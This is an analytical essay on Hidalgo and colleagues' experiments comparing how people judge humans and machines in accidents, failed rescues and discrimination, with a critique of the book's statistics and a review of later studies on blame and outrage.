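# César Hidalgo's experiments on how people judge machines in accidents, discrimination, privacy and job loss

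## How the experiments worked

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues compared people's reactions to the same act when a person performs it and when a machine does. In their experiments, 5,904 people in the United States read short stories about car accidents, rescue operations, hiring, policing, surveillance and layoffs, and then rated what the person or machine had done.

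César Hidalgo, the book's lead author, trained as a physicist and works on economic complexity (the study of the know-how behind what countries produce), data visualization and applied artificial intelligence. Corvinus University of Budapest lists his posts at MIT from 2010 to 2019 and his full professorship at the Toulouse School of Economics since 2024. Hidalgo designed the experiments with his four co-authors, Diana Orghian, Jordi Albo-Canals, Filipa de Almeida and Natalia Martin. Orghian and de Almeida collected the data, and he analysed it and wrote the book's text. MIT Press had reviewers read the work twice, first as a proposal with sample chapters and then in full.

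Hidalgo and colleagues wanted to compare reactions to a machine's mistake with reactions to a person's identical mistake, because a survey about machines alone can't show whether people object to the machine or to the mistake. They studied how people judge and left aside how people should judge, though they think the first question helps with the second. Their example is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than a person. Whether people should resist this tendency is a pressing question only because the tendency exists. It could keep a diagnostic tool that beats doctors from ever reaching patients, if each of the tool's errors draws more anger than a doctor's error would.

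Manh-Tung Ho, who reviewed the book for *Science & Technology Studies*, concludes from it that people should rely less on intention when they judge, so that society gets the most out of AI. The experiments can't support that advice, because they measure how differently people judge humans and machines but can't show which judgements are mistaken. Hidalgo made a similar point in *Man Judging Machine*, an interview with City Journal, and declined to say that people should treat humans and machines alike.

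### Two groups, one story

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the machine condition, where they read only about robots, algorithms and AI systems, or the human condition, where they read only about people and organizations. Each participant judged seven or eight scenarios. The researchers chose these partly at random but avoided giving anyone two near-duplicates. For example, someone who read about a failed tsunami evacuation never saw the version in which the evacuation succeeds. About 150 to 200 people judged each scenario in each condition. The book numbers its main scenarios S1 to S61 and puts 28 more, A1 to A28, in an appendix.

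Random assignment gave people who love gadgets and people who distrust them an equal chance of being placed in either group. The two groups turned out alike in age, gender, religion, ethnicity, education and political views.

Each participant saw only one version of a story, so they could not notice the comparison and even out their answers. However, the two groups may have interpreted the rating scale differently. People judging a machine, for example, might have taken "extremely harmful" to mean extremely harmful *for a machine*. Two groups could then hold the same opinion of an act and still give it different ratings.

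The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. They had to be adults living in the United States who had completed at least 500 earlier studies and had an approval rate of at least 90 percent. Hidalgo and colleagues cite studies that found Mechanical Turk samples about as representative of the US population as those of commercial polling firms.

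The experiments also included an attention check to catch people who skimmed. It asked for an opinion on technology replacing workers, and presented the argument that this would give people more free time for creative work alongside the argument that it would make fortunes for big corporations and leave everyone else unemployed. The text then instructed participants to ignore the question, choose the third option and write the word "algorithm". The team discarded the data of everyone who failed.

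The check used a short debate on automation, an odd choice for a study of attitudes to machines, part of which was about machines taking jobs. Anyone who saw the check before the scenarios read the debate just before judging them. Both conditions got the same text, so the text alone can't explain a difference between them, but it could still have had a stronger effect on the people who went on to judge machines.

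A second complication is that, at the end of the survey, more people in the machine condition said they were worried about AI, and their attitude to science and AI was slightly more negative. Hidalgo and colleagues attribute this to the scenarios, most of which describe something going wrong. That seems right, since the groups otherwise matched well. But if reading seven or eight such scenarios can change people's opinion of AI, the first few may also have affected their answers to the last few.

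### The excavator and the grave

In the book's first scenario, S1, for example, a driver is digging up a site for a new building. The site contains a grave that the driver doesn't know about, fails to notice and digs through. Human remains are later found. The other version is identical except that an autonomous excavator replaces the driver.

Participants then answered ten questions, each on a graded scale. The table lists the questions with the wording used in the human condition. The labels for the ends of the scales are those the book uses for its later scenarios.

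| Question | Lowest answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was the action harmful? | Not harmful at all | Extremely harmful |
| Was it intentional? | Not intentional at all | Extremely intentional |
| How morally wrong or right was it? | Extremely wrong | Extremely right |
| Do you like the driver? | Strongly dislike | Strongly like |
| Would you hire the driver for a similar job? | Definitely not | Definitely yes |
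| Should the driver get a promotion? | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| Should a robot or algorithm replace the driver? | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| Should another person replace the driver? | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| Is the driver responsible? | Not responsible at all | Extremely responsible |
| Would you have done the same? | Definitely not | Definitely yes |

Participants answered different questions about the privacy and job loss scenarios. For the other scenarios, the most important ratings are harm, intention and wrongness. The authors later rescale each rating from 0 to 1 and use all three to fit the moral function, an equation that predicts wrongness from harm and intention. On the rescaled wrongness rating, 0 is "extremely right", 0.5 is neutral and 1 is "extremely wrong". The charts for single scenarios reverse this direction, so a low score on the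 "moral" line means a worse act.

Some of these questions make more sense for a driver than for an excavator. It isn't clear what it would mean to like an excavator, or to be in its situation and do the same. The ratings of harm and wrongness deserve more weight because they concern the act itself.

People rated the autonomous excavator's act as more harmful and more wrong than the driver's. They also liked the driver more and were less inclined to promote the machine. They saw the machine's act as more intentional, although in both versions of the story nobody noticed the grave.

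Hidalgo and colleagues also wanted to know what kind of moral problem each scenario poses. For this they used five dimensions from moral psychology, which they take from the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt:

- Harm covers physical and psychological injury.
- Fairness concerns bias in processes and procedures.
- Loyalty runs from supporting one's group to betraying one's country.
- Authority concerns disrespect for elders or superiors, and rule-breaking.
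- Purity takes in both religious sanctity and personal hygiene.

In a separate round on Mechanical Turk, people saw a list of twenty words, with two positive and two negative words for each dimension. The words for fairness included "impartial" and "unjust", and those for purity included "virtuous" and "obscene". People picked the four words that best described the scenario, and the researchers calculated the share of picks that fell to each dimension, so a scenario could involve more than one.

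In the excavator story, about 40 percent of the words people picked were for purity, about 25 percent for fairness and about 20 percent for harm. Hidalgo and his coauthors read this as strongly purity, with milder elements of fairness and harm. Each dimension has four of the twenty words, so random picking would give each one 20 percent. Purity got twice that, which fits a story about disturbing the dead, while fairness was only slightly above it and harm matched it. The shares also mix praise with blame, because "decent" counts towards purity just as "indecent" does. They show what people thought the story was about, but the ratings are needed to tell whether people approved.

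The word list had the five dimensions built in, so no participant could have come up with a sixth. Ho therefore reads too much into the book's results in taking them as a sign that the five dimensions apply widely. Haidt has since split one of the five, fairness, into fairness and liberty.

### Reading the charts

For every question, the book's charts show a red dot for the average answer in the machine condition and a blue dot for the average in the human condition. The bar through each dot is a 99 percent confidence interval. If the study were repeated many times and the method's assumptions held, about 99 in 100 of these intervals would contain the true average. The bar shows how precisely the study estimated the average, not how much people disagreed. Individual answers usually spread much wider than the bar.

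Such a study can detect fairly small differences, though not tiny ones. If we assume that answers on a 0-to-1 scale have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 0.25, the bar for a group of 175 people reaches about 0.05 to either side of the dot. Two groups of that size must then differ by about 0.07 for the gap to be statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

When two bars overlap, there may or may not be a real difference between them. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a common mistake to conclude from overlap that there is no difference. Its example is two 95 percent intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap even though a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.03. The mistake is even easier to make with 99 percent bars, because they are longer. When two 99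 percent bars of equal length only just touch, the p-value is already about 0.0003. So a clear gap between the red and blue bars is strong evidence of a difference.

In their book, Hidalgo and colleagues wrongly describe a p-value as "the probability that the two answers are the same". The American Statistical Association defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*). For the excavator, the model is that people in general judge the driver and the machine alike, and the p-value is the chance that two random groups would differ by at least as much as these two did. Because the calculation assumes that there is no difference, it can't give the probability that there is none.

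Suppose a study makes 100 comparisons, of which 90 involve no real difference and ten involve a real one that the study always detects. At the usual p-value cut-off of 0.05, the 90 comparisons with no real difference will produce an average of 4.5 false positives. Together with the ten real findings, that makes an average of 14.5 "significant" results, nearly a third of them false. Someone who mistook the p-value for the probability of no difference would expect at most one in twenty to be false.

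The error is in the explanation and doesn't affect the book's calculations. It matters little where p-values are as low as 1 in 10,000, and more where they are borderline. The book gives the usual cut-offs as 1 in 50 and 1 in 100, but the most common is 1 in 20. Hidalgo and his co-authors agree with the statisticians who object to strict cut-offs, which is one reason they print charts for readers to inspect.

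### Limits of the method

Participants judged stories, and Hidalgo and colleagues concede that the results may not carry over to encounters with actual robots. They defend the choice by arguing that stories allow many more situations and much larger samples than a laboratory with a real robot, and that in the coming decades people will often encounter robots through the news or social media. The second argument is fair if the question is how the public will react to a reported accident, but weaker if the question is how people treat a machine they work beside every day. The stories also specify facts that people would dispute in a real inquiry, such as whether the driver knew about the grave.

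Every participant lived in the United States, and Hidalgo told City Journal that the findings don't generalize to other cultures. Ho thinks the book should have given more space to cultural differences. Ho expects Americans to be more suspicious of government use of AI than people in East Asian countries with more communitarian values, but the book has no data to test this prediction. The participants also answered before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, at a time when far fewer people had used a machine that could hold a conversation.

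The book also makes many comparisons. Leaving out privacy and job loss, it has about 70 scenarios with roughly ten questions each, or some 700 comparisons between the two conditions. If people judged humans and machines identically, about seven comparisons would still be significant at the 1 percent level by chance, and about 35 at the 5 percent level. Wasserstein and Lazar warn that nobody can interpret a p-value properly without knowing how many analyses the researchers ran and how they chose which to report. A small gap on one question in one scenario is therefore weak evidence, and a gap that recurs across several similar scenarios is better evidence, though not as good as if each scenario had new participants. Each person answered seven or eight scenarios, so a group that happened to include a few severe judges would look severe in all of them.

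## Accidents and failed rescues

Hidalgo and colleagues wrote four scenarios about car accidents, and in all four people judged a driverless car more harshly than a human driver. Each story concerns a vehicle that works for a supermarket chain:

- In S11, on a sunny spring day, a pedestrian runs in front of the vehicle, which hits them. The pedestrian goes to hospital.
- In S12, a dog jumps in front of the vehicle and ends up at the vet.
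- In S13, on a cold and windy day, the vehicle swerves to avoid a falling tree, goes out of control and seriously injures a pedestrian on the sidewalk.
- In S14, the vehicle swerves in the same way and seriously injures a dog.

People liked the human driver more, thought the driver's action more morally right and were more likely to say they would have done the same. They also rated the accident as more harmful when the car was driverless, although the injury was identical. The difference in perceived harm was small in most stories and large in S13. It's hard to tell why, because the pedestrian in S13 had a worse injury than the one in S11 but also did nothing to cause it, whereas the one in S11 ran into the road.

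Nobody in these stories means to hit anyone, yet people rated the driverless car's action as slightly more intentional than the driver's. In most of the book's scenarios, they saw more intention in the human. The exceptions are all mishaps: the four car accidents, the excavator that digs up a grave, a stadium announcer who plays the wrong national anthem, and a demolition crew that shreds a flag by oversight. The book counts six exceptions but lists these seven.

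Hidalgo and colleagues think that people are more likely to see an accident as error, rather than misfortune, when a machine causes it. If a driver hits someone who runs into the road, people consider the driver unlucky. If a driverless car does the same, they suspect that something in the car failed, and they excuse it less.

This reading fits the ratings, but the researchers never asked participants what they thought had caused the accident. People may also have understood "intentional" differently for a machine. A car that swerves is following its software, so the swerve is intentional in that sense even if the injury isn't. Participants also didn't know how fast the vehicle was going or whether it could have stopped. If they expected a driverless car to have better sensors and faster reactions than a person, they could reasonably have inferred a fault from the collision. Their harsher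 judgement would then come from a belief about what the car should be able to do rather than from a double standard.

The differences are also smaller than Hidalgo and colleagues suggest in their book, where they call the evaluations extreme. On the wrongness scale, where 0.5 is neutral, people on average rated the driver's action on the "right" side and the driverless car's on the "wrong" side. Average wrongness was below 0.65 in every scenario in this group, so people thought even the machine's action only mildly wrong.

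### A gamble with a town

In the tsunami scenarios, a politician or an algorithm is responsible for the safety of a coastal town of 10,000 people. The choice is between saving half the town for certain and trying to evacuate everyone, with a 50 percent chance of success. If a failed evacuation kills everybody, both options save 5,000 people on average. The story has three endings.

In S2, the politician or algorithm tries to save everyone, but the evacuation fails and many people die. Participants rated the politician's decision as more morally right and the algorithm's as more harmful. They also liked the politician more and were more likely to say they would have made the same choice. As with the cars, the average moral ratings fell on opposite sides of neutral, with the politician's failed attempt rated slightly right and the algorithm's slightly wrong.

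In S3, the gamble succeeds and everyone lives. People again rated the politician better than the algorithm. They thought the politician's decision was more morally right and were more willing to hire or promote the politician. In S4, the politician or algorithm takes the sure option and saves half the town. People saw more intention in the politician's choice but otherwise rated the two about equally.

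Hidalgo and colleagues offer algorithm aversion, which an algorithm's errors tend to set off, as one explanation. This could explain the ratings for the failed evacuation but not for the successful one, where the algorithm made no error and still got less credit than the politician. A general objection to algorithms making life-and-death decisions doesn't fit the results either, because it should also have lowered the algorithm's ratings in S4, where the algorithm knowingly leaves half the town to die.

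They also suggest that people expect a person in charge to treat every life as worth saving, and therefore to try to save everyone even when that is risky. A politician who tries and fails still gets credit for trying, while an algorithm that fails looks defective. This explanation does better than algorithm aversion because it also accounts for S4, where the politician settles for saving half the town and so loses the credit for trying to save everyone. However, it is an interpretation of the ratings, as the survey had no questions about the politician's motives or what people expected of an algorithm.

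The book's appendix has two more versions of the same choice. In A1 to A3, a forest fire threatens two towns of about 100,000 people each. One firewall will certainly save one town, and two firewalls have an even chance of saving both towns or losing both. In A4 to A6, a hurricane threatens two cities of 500,000 people each. The results were similar, so the pattern doesn't depend on the type of disaster or the number of lives at risk.

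People were also harsher on the machine in two scenarios about killings by police or security. In A11, a police officer or an "AI police officer" goes ahead with an ambush of a drug cartel in a place full of innocent people, and several civilians are killed or injured in the shoot-out. In A24, a subway officer or a computer vision system mistakes a foreign businessman for a terrorist, orders him to stop and shoots him when he reaches for his identification. Hidalgo and colleagues describe both as accidental manslaughter, but that describes A24 poorly because the shooter fires on purpose. These cases are hard to explain as misfortune because someone made a decision that turned out terribly.

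The identical wording also makes the machine version of A24 odd, because a computer vision system "feels threatened" and fires a weapon. Some participants may have objected to anyone arming such a system, rather than thinking it handled the situation worse than the officer did.

### A trolley problem with a robot

In the experiments described so far, people judged the machine as harshly as the human, or more harshly. But in an experiment in the appendix, people blamed the human more for a death. It repeats a 2015 study by Malle and colleagues based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway vehicle so that it kills one person instead of several.

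In this version, a repairman or a repair robot is inspecting the rails in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall, killing them. The repairman or robot can switch it to a side rail, which would save the four but kill one miner working there. Malle and colleagues found that people blamed the human for diverting the train and the robot for not diverting it.

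Hidalgo and colleagues ran the repeat with 711 people, though a footnote in the book's introduction gives the number as 200. Unlike in the main experiments, each person judged both the repairman and the robot. Half read that the repairman or robot diverted the train, and half read that they left it alone. About half of the participants also read that the single miner was the repairman's father or the robot's builder.

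Without this tie, 31 percent of people called the repairman's action wrong when he diverted the train, and the same share did when he didn't. For the robot, the figures were 21 percent when it diverted the train and 27 percent when it didn't. That gap of 6 percentage points is in the direction Malle and colleagues had found, but it isn't statistically significant, because the 95 percent margin of error with roughly 180 people in each group is about 9 points. The repeat therefore neither confirmed nor ruled out the original result for robots.

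The clearer result is that people blamed the repairman more than the robot overall, with means of 45 and 37 on a scale from 0 to 100. When the single miner was the repairman's father, 39 percent thought it wrong to divert the train and 20 percent thought it wrong not to. In that case, people blamed the repairman more than the robot for diverting it (52 versus 38), but blamed them about equally for doing nothing (30 and 32).

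This doesn't fit a simple rule that people judge machines more harshly whenever someone gets hurt. More people also called the repairman's action wrong than the robot's, so the robot's low blame score doesn't seem to be only a sign that people think robots can't deserve blame. The choice itself may be a better explanation. People can admire a politician who gambles on a full evacuation for trying to save everyone, but the repairman can't save everyone, and if he acts he kills a man who was in no danger.

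### Cars with two drivers

The car scenarios also seem to conflict with the result in the title of a 2020 paper by Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and their co-authors, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They described fatal crashes of cars with a main driver and a backup driver who monitors and can intervene, either of whom could be a human or a machine. In the crucial cases, the main driver fails to swerve away from a pedestrian and the backup driver fails to correct the mistake.

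People blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies, whichever was the main driver. The table shows the size of the difference.

| Study | Participants | How people read about the crash | Extra blame on the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Short description, with a choice between killing five people and killing one | 3.6 |
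| 4 | 375 | Mock news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Mock news article | 2.6 |

Studies 1 to 3 combine ratings of blame with ratings of how much each driver caused the death, while studies 4 and 5 measure only blame.

Hidalgo and colleagues reply that the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because their own accidents have outside causes, such as a falling tree, while the drivers in the other experiments make mistakes. That difference probably matters less than whether there is a human to share the blame. In study 2, Awad and colleagues also described a fully automated car that makes the fatal mistake with no human driver. People gave the machine side (the car or the company that made it) an average of 75.6 points. The average fell to 59.5 when a human was supposed to be monitoring the machine, and to 48.5 when a human was driving and the machine was the backup. The machine made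 a mistake in all three cases, so the mistake can't explain why people were more lenient when a human shared the blame.

Other cases from the same experiments support this. When the main driver was on a safe course and the backup driver wrongly steered into the pedestrian, people blamed whoever had made the mistake, and the blame differed by about 3 points at most between humans and machines. The driverless cars in S11 to S14 have no human backup, so the leniency that Awad and colleagues found wouldn't apply to them even if the cars had made mistakes. But neither team described a car with two drivers in an accident that was nobody's fault, which would be needed to separate the two explanations fully.

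Studies 4 and 5 in the table used the same design and materials, but study 4 recruited people on Mechanical Turk, while the polling company YouGov supplied a nationally representative sample for study 5. The difference between human and machine shrank from 10.7 points to 2.6. Hidalgo and colleagues recruited everyone for the book's experiments on Mechanical Turk and never repeated their scenarios with a representative sample. The direction of their results may well hold for the US public, but the size is less certain.

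### Later studies of blame

Later studies have found that people blame machines more than humans in some cases and less in others. Reviewing earlier work in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the direction depends on the comparison. They note that machines received less blame in cars with two drivers, whereas a study by Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in all the situations tested.

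Some of the disagreement may come from what people know about the accident. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, including Malle and Awad, ran an experiment with 2,647 people. Participants blamed driverless cars more than human drivers when the details of the accident were unspecified. Blame depended on intention and on what the researchers call prevention effort. This fits S11 to S14, where readers learn almost nothing about what the driver or car did to prevent the collision and so have to fill it in themselves.

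When a story makes clear who did something wrong, the difference in blame between humans and machines can disappear. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions, in which a human or a machine either broke a norm or followed it. Breaking a norm increased blame by a similar amount for humans and machines. In the third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. This is a reason for caution when comparing Hidalgo's book with studies of shared control, because dividing blame within one crash is a different task from judging a single driver.

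Findings on partly automated cars conflict. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes a study in which people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human driver. But in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver, which agrees with Awad and colleagues. This result goes further than theirs, because participants blamed the driver even though they recognized that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

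Full automation largely moves blame away from the person in the car. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants divided blame among the driver or user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, the manufacturer and the government. They gave users of fully autonomous vehicles little blame and manufacturers and the government a lot. They blamed the government more for more severe crashes, but severity didn't change how blame varied with the type of vehicle. So people in the book's experiments who rated a driverless car's action as wrong may really have been criticizing the company that built it or the officials who allowed it on the road.

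There is less evidence on reactions to real crashes. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites an analysis of social media comments about automated-vehicle crashes. The commenters blamed the driving systems, the human drivers and the publicity around the vehicles, but the analysis does not show whether they would have judged an ordinary driver less harshly for the same crash.

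In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) found that judges treated injuries caused by a driverless car as more serious than identical injuries caused by a human-driven car. This is close to the book's result on harm, and it comes from people whose job is to assess such cases. Rachlinski and Wistrich suspect that judges' distrust of driverless cars could expose manufacturers and consumers to more liability than they face with conventional cars.

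A court can't make a machine pay, however, so someone else has to bear any blame placed on it. Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign that blame by asking 199 people in the United States to act as jurors. The cases involved generative AI, not cars, and included a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. Each participant divided fault in two cases among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI itself, then did so again after learning that the AI couldn't legally bear any. At first, 36 percent of participants put some fault on the AI. When they had to reassign it, some went to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 percent of the cases in which someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. Under contributory negligence, a rule that denies compensation to anyone even partly at fault, a victim loses all compensation if a juror moves even one percentage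 point of the AI's blame to them.

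## Discrimination by people and by algorithms

Hidalgo and colleagues found that people judged a biased person somewhat more harshly than an equally biased machine, whereas in accidents they were mostly harsher on machines. The experiments on discrimination used 24 scenarios, S19 to S42, in four settings. In each scenario, an organization brings in a new person or machine, and auditors later find out how Hispanic, African American or Asian people have fared. The newcomer is biased in half of the scenarios and corrects an earlier bias in the other half.

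| Setting | Newcomer | Bias committed | Bias corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (S19–S24) | A manager or algorithm that screens job candidates | Never selects candidates from the group, even when they are equally qualified | Produces a fairer process for the group |
| College admissions (S25–S30) | A recruiter or algorithm that evaluates grades, test scores and recommendation letters | Is biased against applicants from the group | Is fairer to applicants from the group |
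| Pay (S31–S36) | A manager or algorithm that decides yearly raises at a financial company | Consistently gives the group lower raises than equal colleagues | Is fairer to employees from the group |
| Policing (S37–S42) | A squad of police officers or police robots in a high-crime neighbourhood | Detains a disproportionate share of innocent people from the group | Is fairer to innocent people from the group |

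In all twelve scenarios with a biased newcomer, participants saw more intention in the person than in the machine. They also held the person more responsible for both the action and the discriminatory outcome. They tended to rate the person's action as slightly more wrong and, in several scenarios, slightly more harmful.

The difference was clearest in college admissions when the applicants were African American or Hispanic. Hidalgo and colleagues attribute this to stereotypes, because these groups face more discrimination than Asians when intellectual ability is at issue. Stereotypes could explain why the results differ between ethnic groups, but the wording of the stories may partly explain why admissions stands out from the other settings. The hiring and pay stories describe what the newcomer did to equally qualified people. The admissions story only calls the newcomer "biased", which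 suggests prejudice in a recruiter but may suggest only skewed data in an algorithm.

Participants blamed the biased person more, but they still preferred another person to a machine as the replacement. Hidalgo and colleagues call this paradoxical and take it as a sign of algorithm aversion. It isn't much of a paradox, because someone can want a biased manager gone without thinking that managers in general are biased, and nothing in the story suggests that an algorithm would do better.

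When the newcomer corrected a bias, people were generally more willing to promote a human than a machine. Other differences were mostly weak, except in policing, where participants rated the officers' actions as much better than the robots' on several questions. When innocent people were detained, however, participants rated the officers' actions as worse than the robots'. Some participants may have disliked the idea of robots policing a neighbourhood, however fairly, but that dislike should have lowered the robots' ratings in both cases.

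Readers weren't told whether the newcomer meant to correct anything. They may have assumed that a manager with a fairer record had made an effort, and that an algorithm with the same record was just working properly.

### An equation for wrongness

Hidalgo and colleagues use their moral function to look for a pattern behind both the accidents and the discrimination. Leaving out a constant and the terms for individual participants, it is:

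W = B1·H + B2·I + B3·H·I

W is wrongness, H is harm and I is intention, each on a scale from 0 to 1. B1 is the effect of harm when there is no intention, and B2 is the effect of intention when there is no harm. B3 measures how much harm and intention strengthen each other. The researchers fitted the equation separately for machines and humans, using more than 27,000 responses from all the scenarios with these three ratings.

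The first three rows of the table give the coefficients of the book's simpler fit, which doesn't adjust for some participants judging more severely than others. The last two rows are not in the book but are calculated from its coefficients.

| | Machines | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (B1) | 0.345 | 0.182 |
| Intention (B2) | −0.168 | −0.163 |
| Harm × intention (B3) | 0.303 | 0.513 |
| Effect of harm when intention is 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
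| Effect of harm when intention is 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The effect of harm on wrongness is B1 + B3·I, where I is how intentional the act seems. If a human act has an intention rating of 0.1, being extremely harmful rather than harmless would raise its wrongness score by 0.182 + 0.513 × 0.1, or about 0.23. For a machine with the same intention rating, the difference would be 0.38. As intention rises, the effect of harm grows faster for humans, and the two effects are equal at an intention rating of about 0.78.

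Accidents involve little intention. People largely excuse a driver who hits someone unintentionally, but they excuse a driverless car less. Discrimination involves more intention, so people who discriminate don't have this excuse.

At an intention rating of 0.9, however, harm counts almost equally for humans and machines. People judge a biased manager more harshly than a biased algorithm mainly because they see more intention in the manager. If participants rate the manager's intention at 0.8 and the algorithm's at 0.5, the effect of harm is 0.59 for the manager and 0.50 for the algorithm. Hidalgo and colleagues also conclude that differences in perceived intention explain most of why people judge humans more harshly in cases of unfairness. They don't think these differences explain why people judge machines more harshly in cases of physical harm.

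These figures measure how steeply wrongness rises with harm, but which agent scores higher also depends on the constants. With those included, the fitted equations predict higher wrongness scores for humans only at the highest levels of harm and intention, and for machines everywhere else.

The equation also fits the extra credit participants gave humans for correcting a bias. B2 is negative, so when an act does little harm, more intention makes it look better. This effect is almost the same size for humans and machines, but participants saw more intention in the humans.

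### Intentions for humans, outcomes for machines?

Hidalgo and colleagues summarize their results as "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes", which they acknowledge is a simplification. It is partly true. When harm is 0.9, going from no intention to full intention adds about 0.30 to the wrongness of a human's act but only 0.10 to a machine's.

But people judge humans by outcomes too. Harm alone explains more than 40 percent of the variation in how wrong people judge an action to be, for both humans and machines, while intention alone explains at most 2 percent. The equation with harm, intention and their interaction explains 43 percent for machines and 48 percent for humans.

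The 2 percent figure understates the importance of intention. People rated unintentional acts as close to neutral, but intentional acts could be very wrong or very right. If intention makes bad acts worse and good acts better, the two effects largely cancel out in an equation that contains only intention. A more accurate version of the slogan would be that harm matters in judging both humans and machines, and that a lack of intention excuses a human more than a machine.

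Even this version describes how the ratings are correlated, not what causes them. The equation treats harm and intention as inputs to a judgement of wrongness. But the same participants gave all three ratings, and someone who already thinks an act is wrong may therefore rate it as more harmful and more deliberate. The harm and intention ratings also depended on whether a human or a machine performed the act. Hidalgo and colleagues call their use of these ratings as inputs a "heroic assumption", one that even the people making it would consider untrue.

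The exact crossing point doesn't mean much, because it depends on the fit. In the fit that adjusts for individual participants, the coefficients for harm and for the interaction are 0.368 and 0.354 for machines, and 0.208 and 0.540 for humans. The lines cross at about 0.86 instead of 0.78. The general pattern is the same, but a case with an intention rating of 0.8 would fall below the crossing point instead of above it.

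The police ambush and the subway shooting don't fit the pattern. Both scored high on harm and wrongness, yet people judged the machine more harshly. This suggests that the type of harm matters as well as the intention. Accidents and discrimination differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which difference reverses the result. A better test would keep the story the same and vary only the intention, such as by comparing a manager who rejects Hispanic candidates on purpose with one who does it without noticing.

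Participants saw much more intention in biased humans than in biased machines but rated the humans' actions as only slightly more wrong. Hidalgo and colleagues infer that people judge unfair treatment by its outcome, a conclusion that is hard to reconcile with their slogan. They liken this to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that discriminatory outcomes can violate the ban on employment discrimination in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, whatever the employer's intent.

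If people judged humans by their intentions, though, a large difference in intention should have led to a large difference in wrongness. It may not have because average wrongness in these scenarios was already above 0.75, which left limited room for the humans to score higher. Participants may also have thought that excluding people because of their ethnicity is about equally wrong whether a human or a machine does it.

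### Outrage and the motive behind it

Later experiments that measured outrage found a clearer difference between reactions to human and algorithmic discrimination. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of discrimination against women in hiring. In most of them, a human resources specialist or an algorithm rates women lower than men, so a technology company hires almost no women.

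In the main test, with 770 people in the United States, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did. A first sample of 240 had not shown a significant difference, so the researchers recruited more participants under a registered plan. Five further experiments on race, age and gender discrimination all found less outrage at algorithms, with differences of 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest difference came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the UK population. The direction of the effect therefore looks reliable, but its size in the general public may be modest.

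Bigman and colleagues explain the difference in outrage by motive, which differs slightly from intention. A manager might reject women because he dislikes them or because he believes they will soon leave. Both rejections are intentional, but dislike is a prejudiced motive. In the main test, people saw more prejudice in the specialist than in the algorithm (75 versus 59 out of 100). This gap in perceived prejudice statistically accounted for the difference in outrage, even after the researchers controlled for intention. The book's experiments measured intention but not motive, so they may have missed part of what people hold against a biased person.

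In another of the eight studies, the researchers varied who had programmed the algorithm. Outrage averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale when the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, and 4.96 when they worked for an egalitarian one. Outrage at a biased human averaged 5.85. So an algorithm can provoke about as much outrage as a person if people know something bad about its programmers.

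Ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to explain the milder reaction to algorithms. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, outrage was again lower when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and the gap was wider among those who reported knowing more about AI.

People can be about as outraged at a company whose algorithm discriminates as at one whose specialist does. In a study with 458 people, participants were angrier at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a specialist, even before they read about any discrimination (24 versus 11 out of 100). Afterwards, outrage was 65 for the company with the algorithm and 60 for the company with the specialist, which isn't a significant difference. Discrimination by the algorithm added less outrage, but participants were already angrier at the company that used it.

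Intent still matters in some legal claims, despite *Griggs*. Title VII allows lawsuits for intentional discrimination, and Bigman and colleagues asked 225 men whether a company facing such a lawsuit was liable. Support for liability averaged 67 out of 100 when a specialist had discriminated and 49 when an algorithm had. The participants weren't a real jury and never heard evidence from either side, but the gap is much larger than the book's small differences in wrongness would suggest. Participants may have given intent more weight because they had read that the claim required proof of it.

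According to *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* (2025), many psychological studies have found greater tolerance of AI. But in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (2022), Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson report four studies with 1,252 participants in which people saw more sexism behind an algorithm's discrimination than behind a human's. This contradicts the explanation by motive, even though Bigman had also worked on the studies that support it. The work is a conference poster whose short abstract doesn't explain the reversal, so it carries less weight than the longer series of experiments, though it leaves the question open.

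All these participants judged discrimination against somebody else. *For Me or Against Me?* examines how people react to unfavourable decisions about themselves. They reacted less negatively when the decision came from AI, because they considered AI fairer. However, the decisions weren't necessarily discriminatory, and a rejected applicant who learned that an algorithm had marked her down for being a woman might react very differently.

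### What counts as correcting a bias

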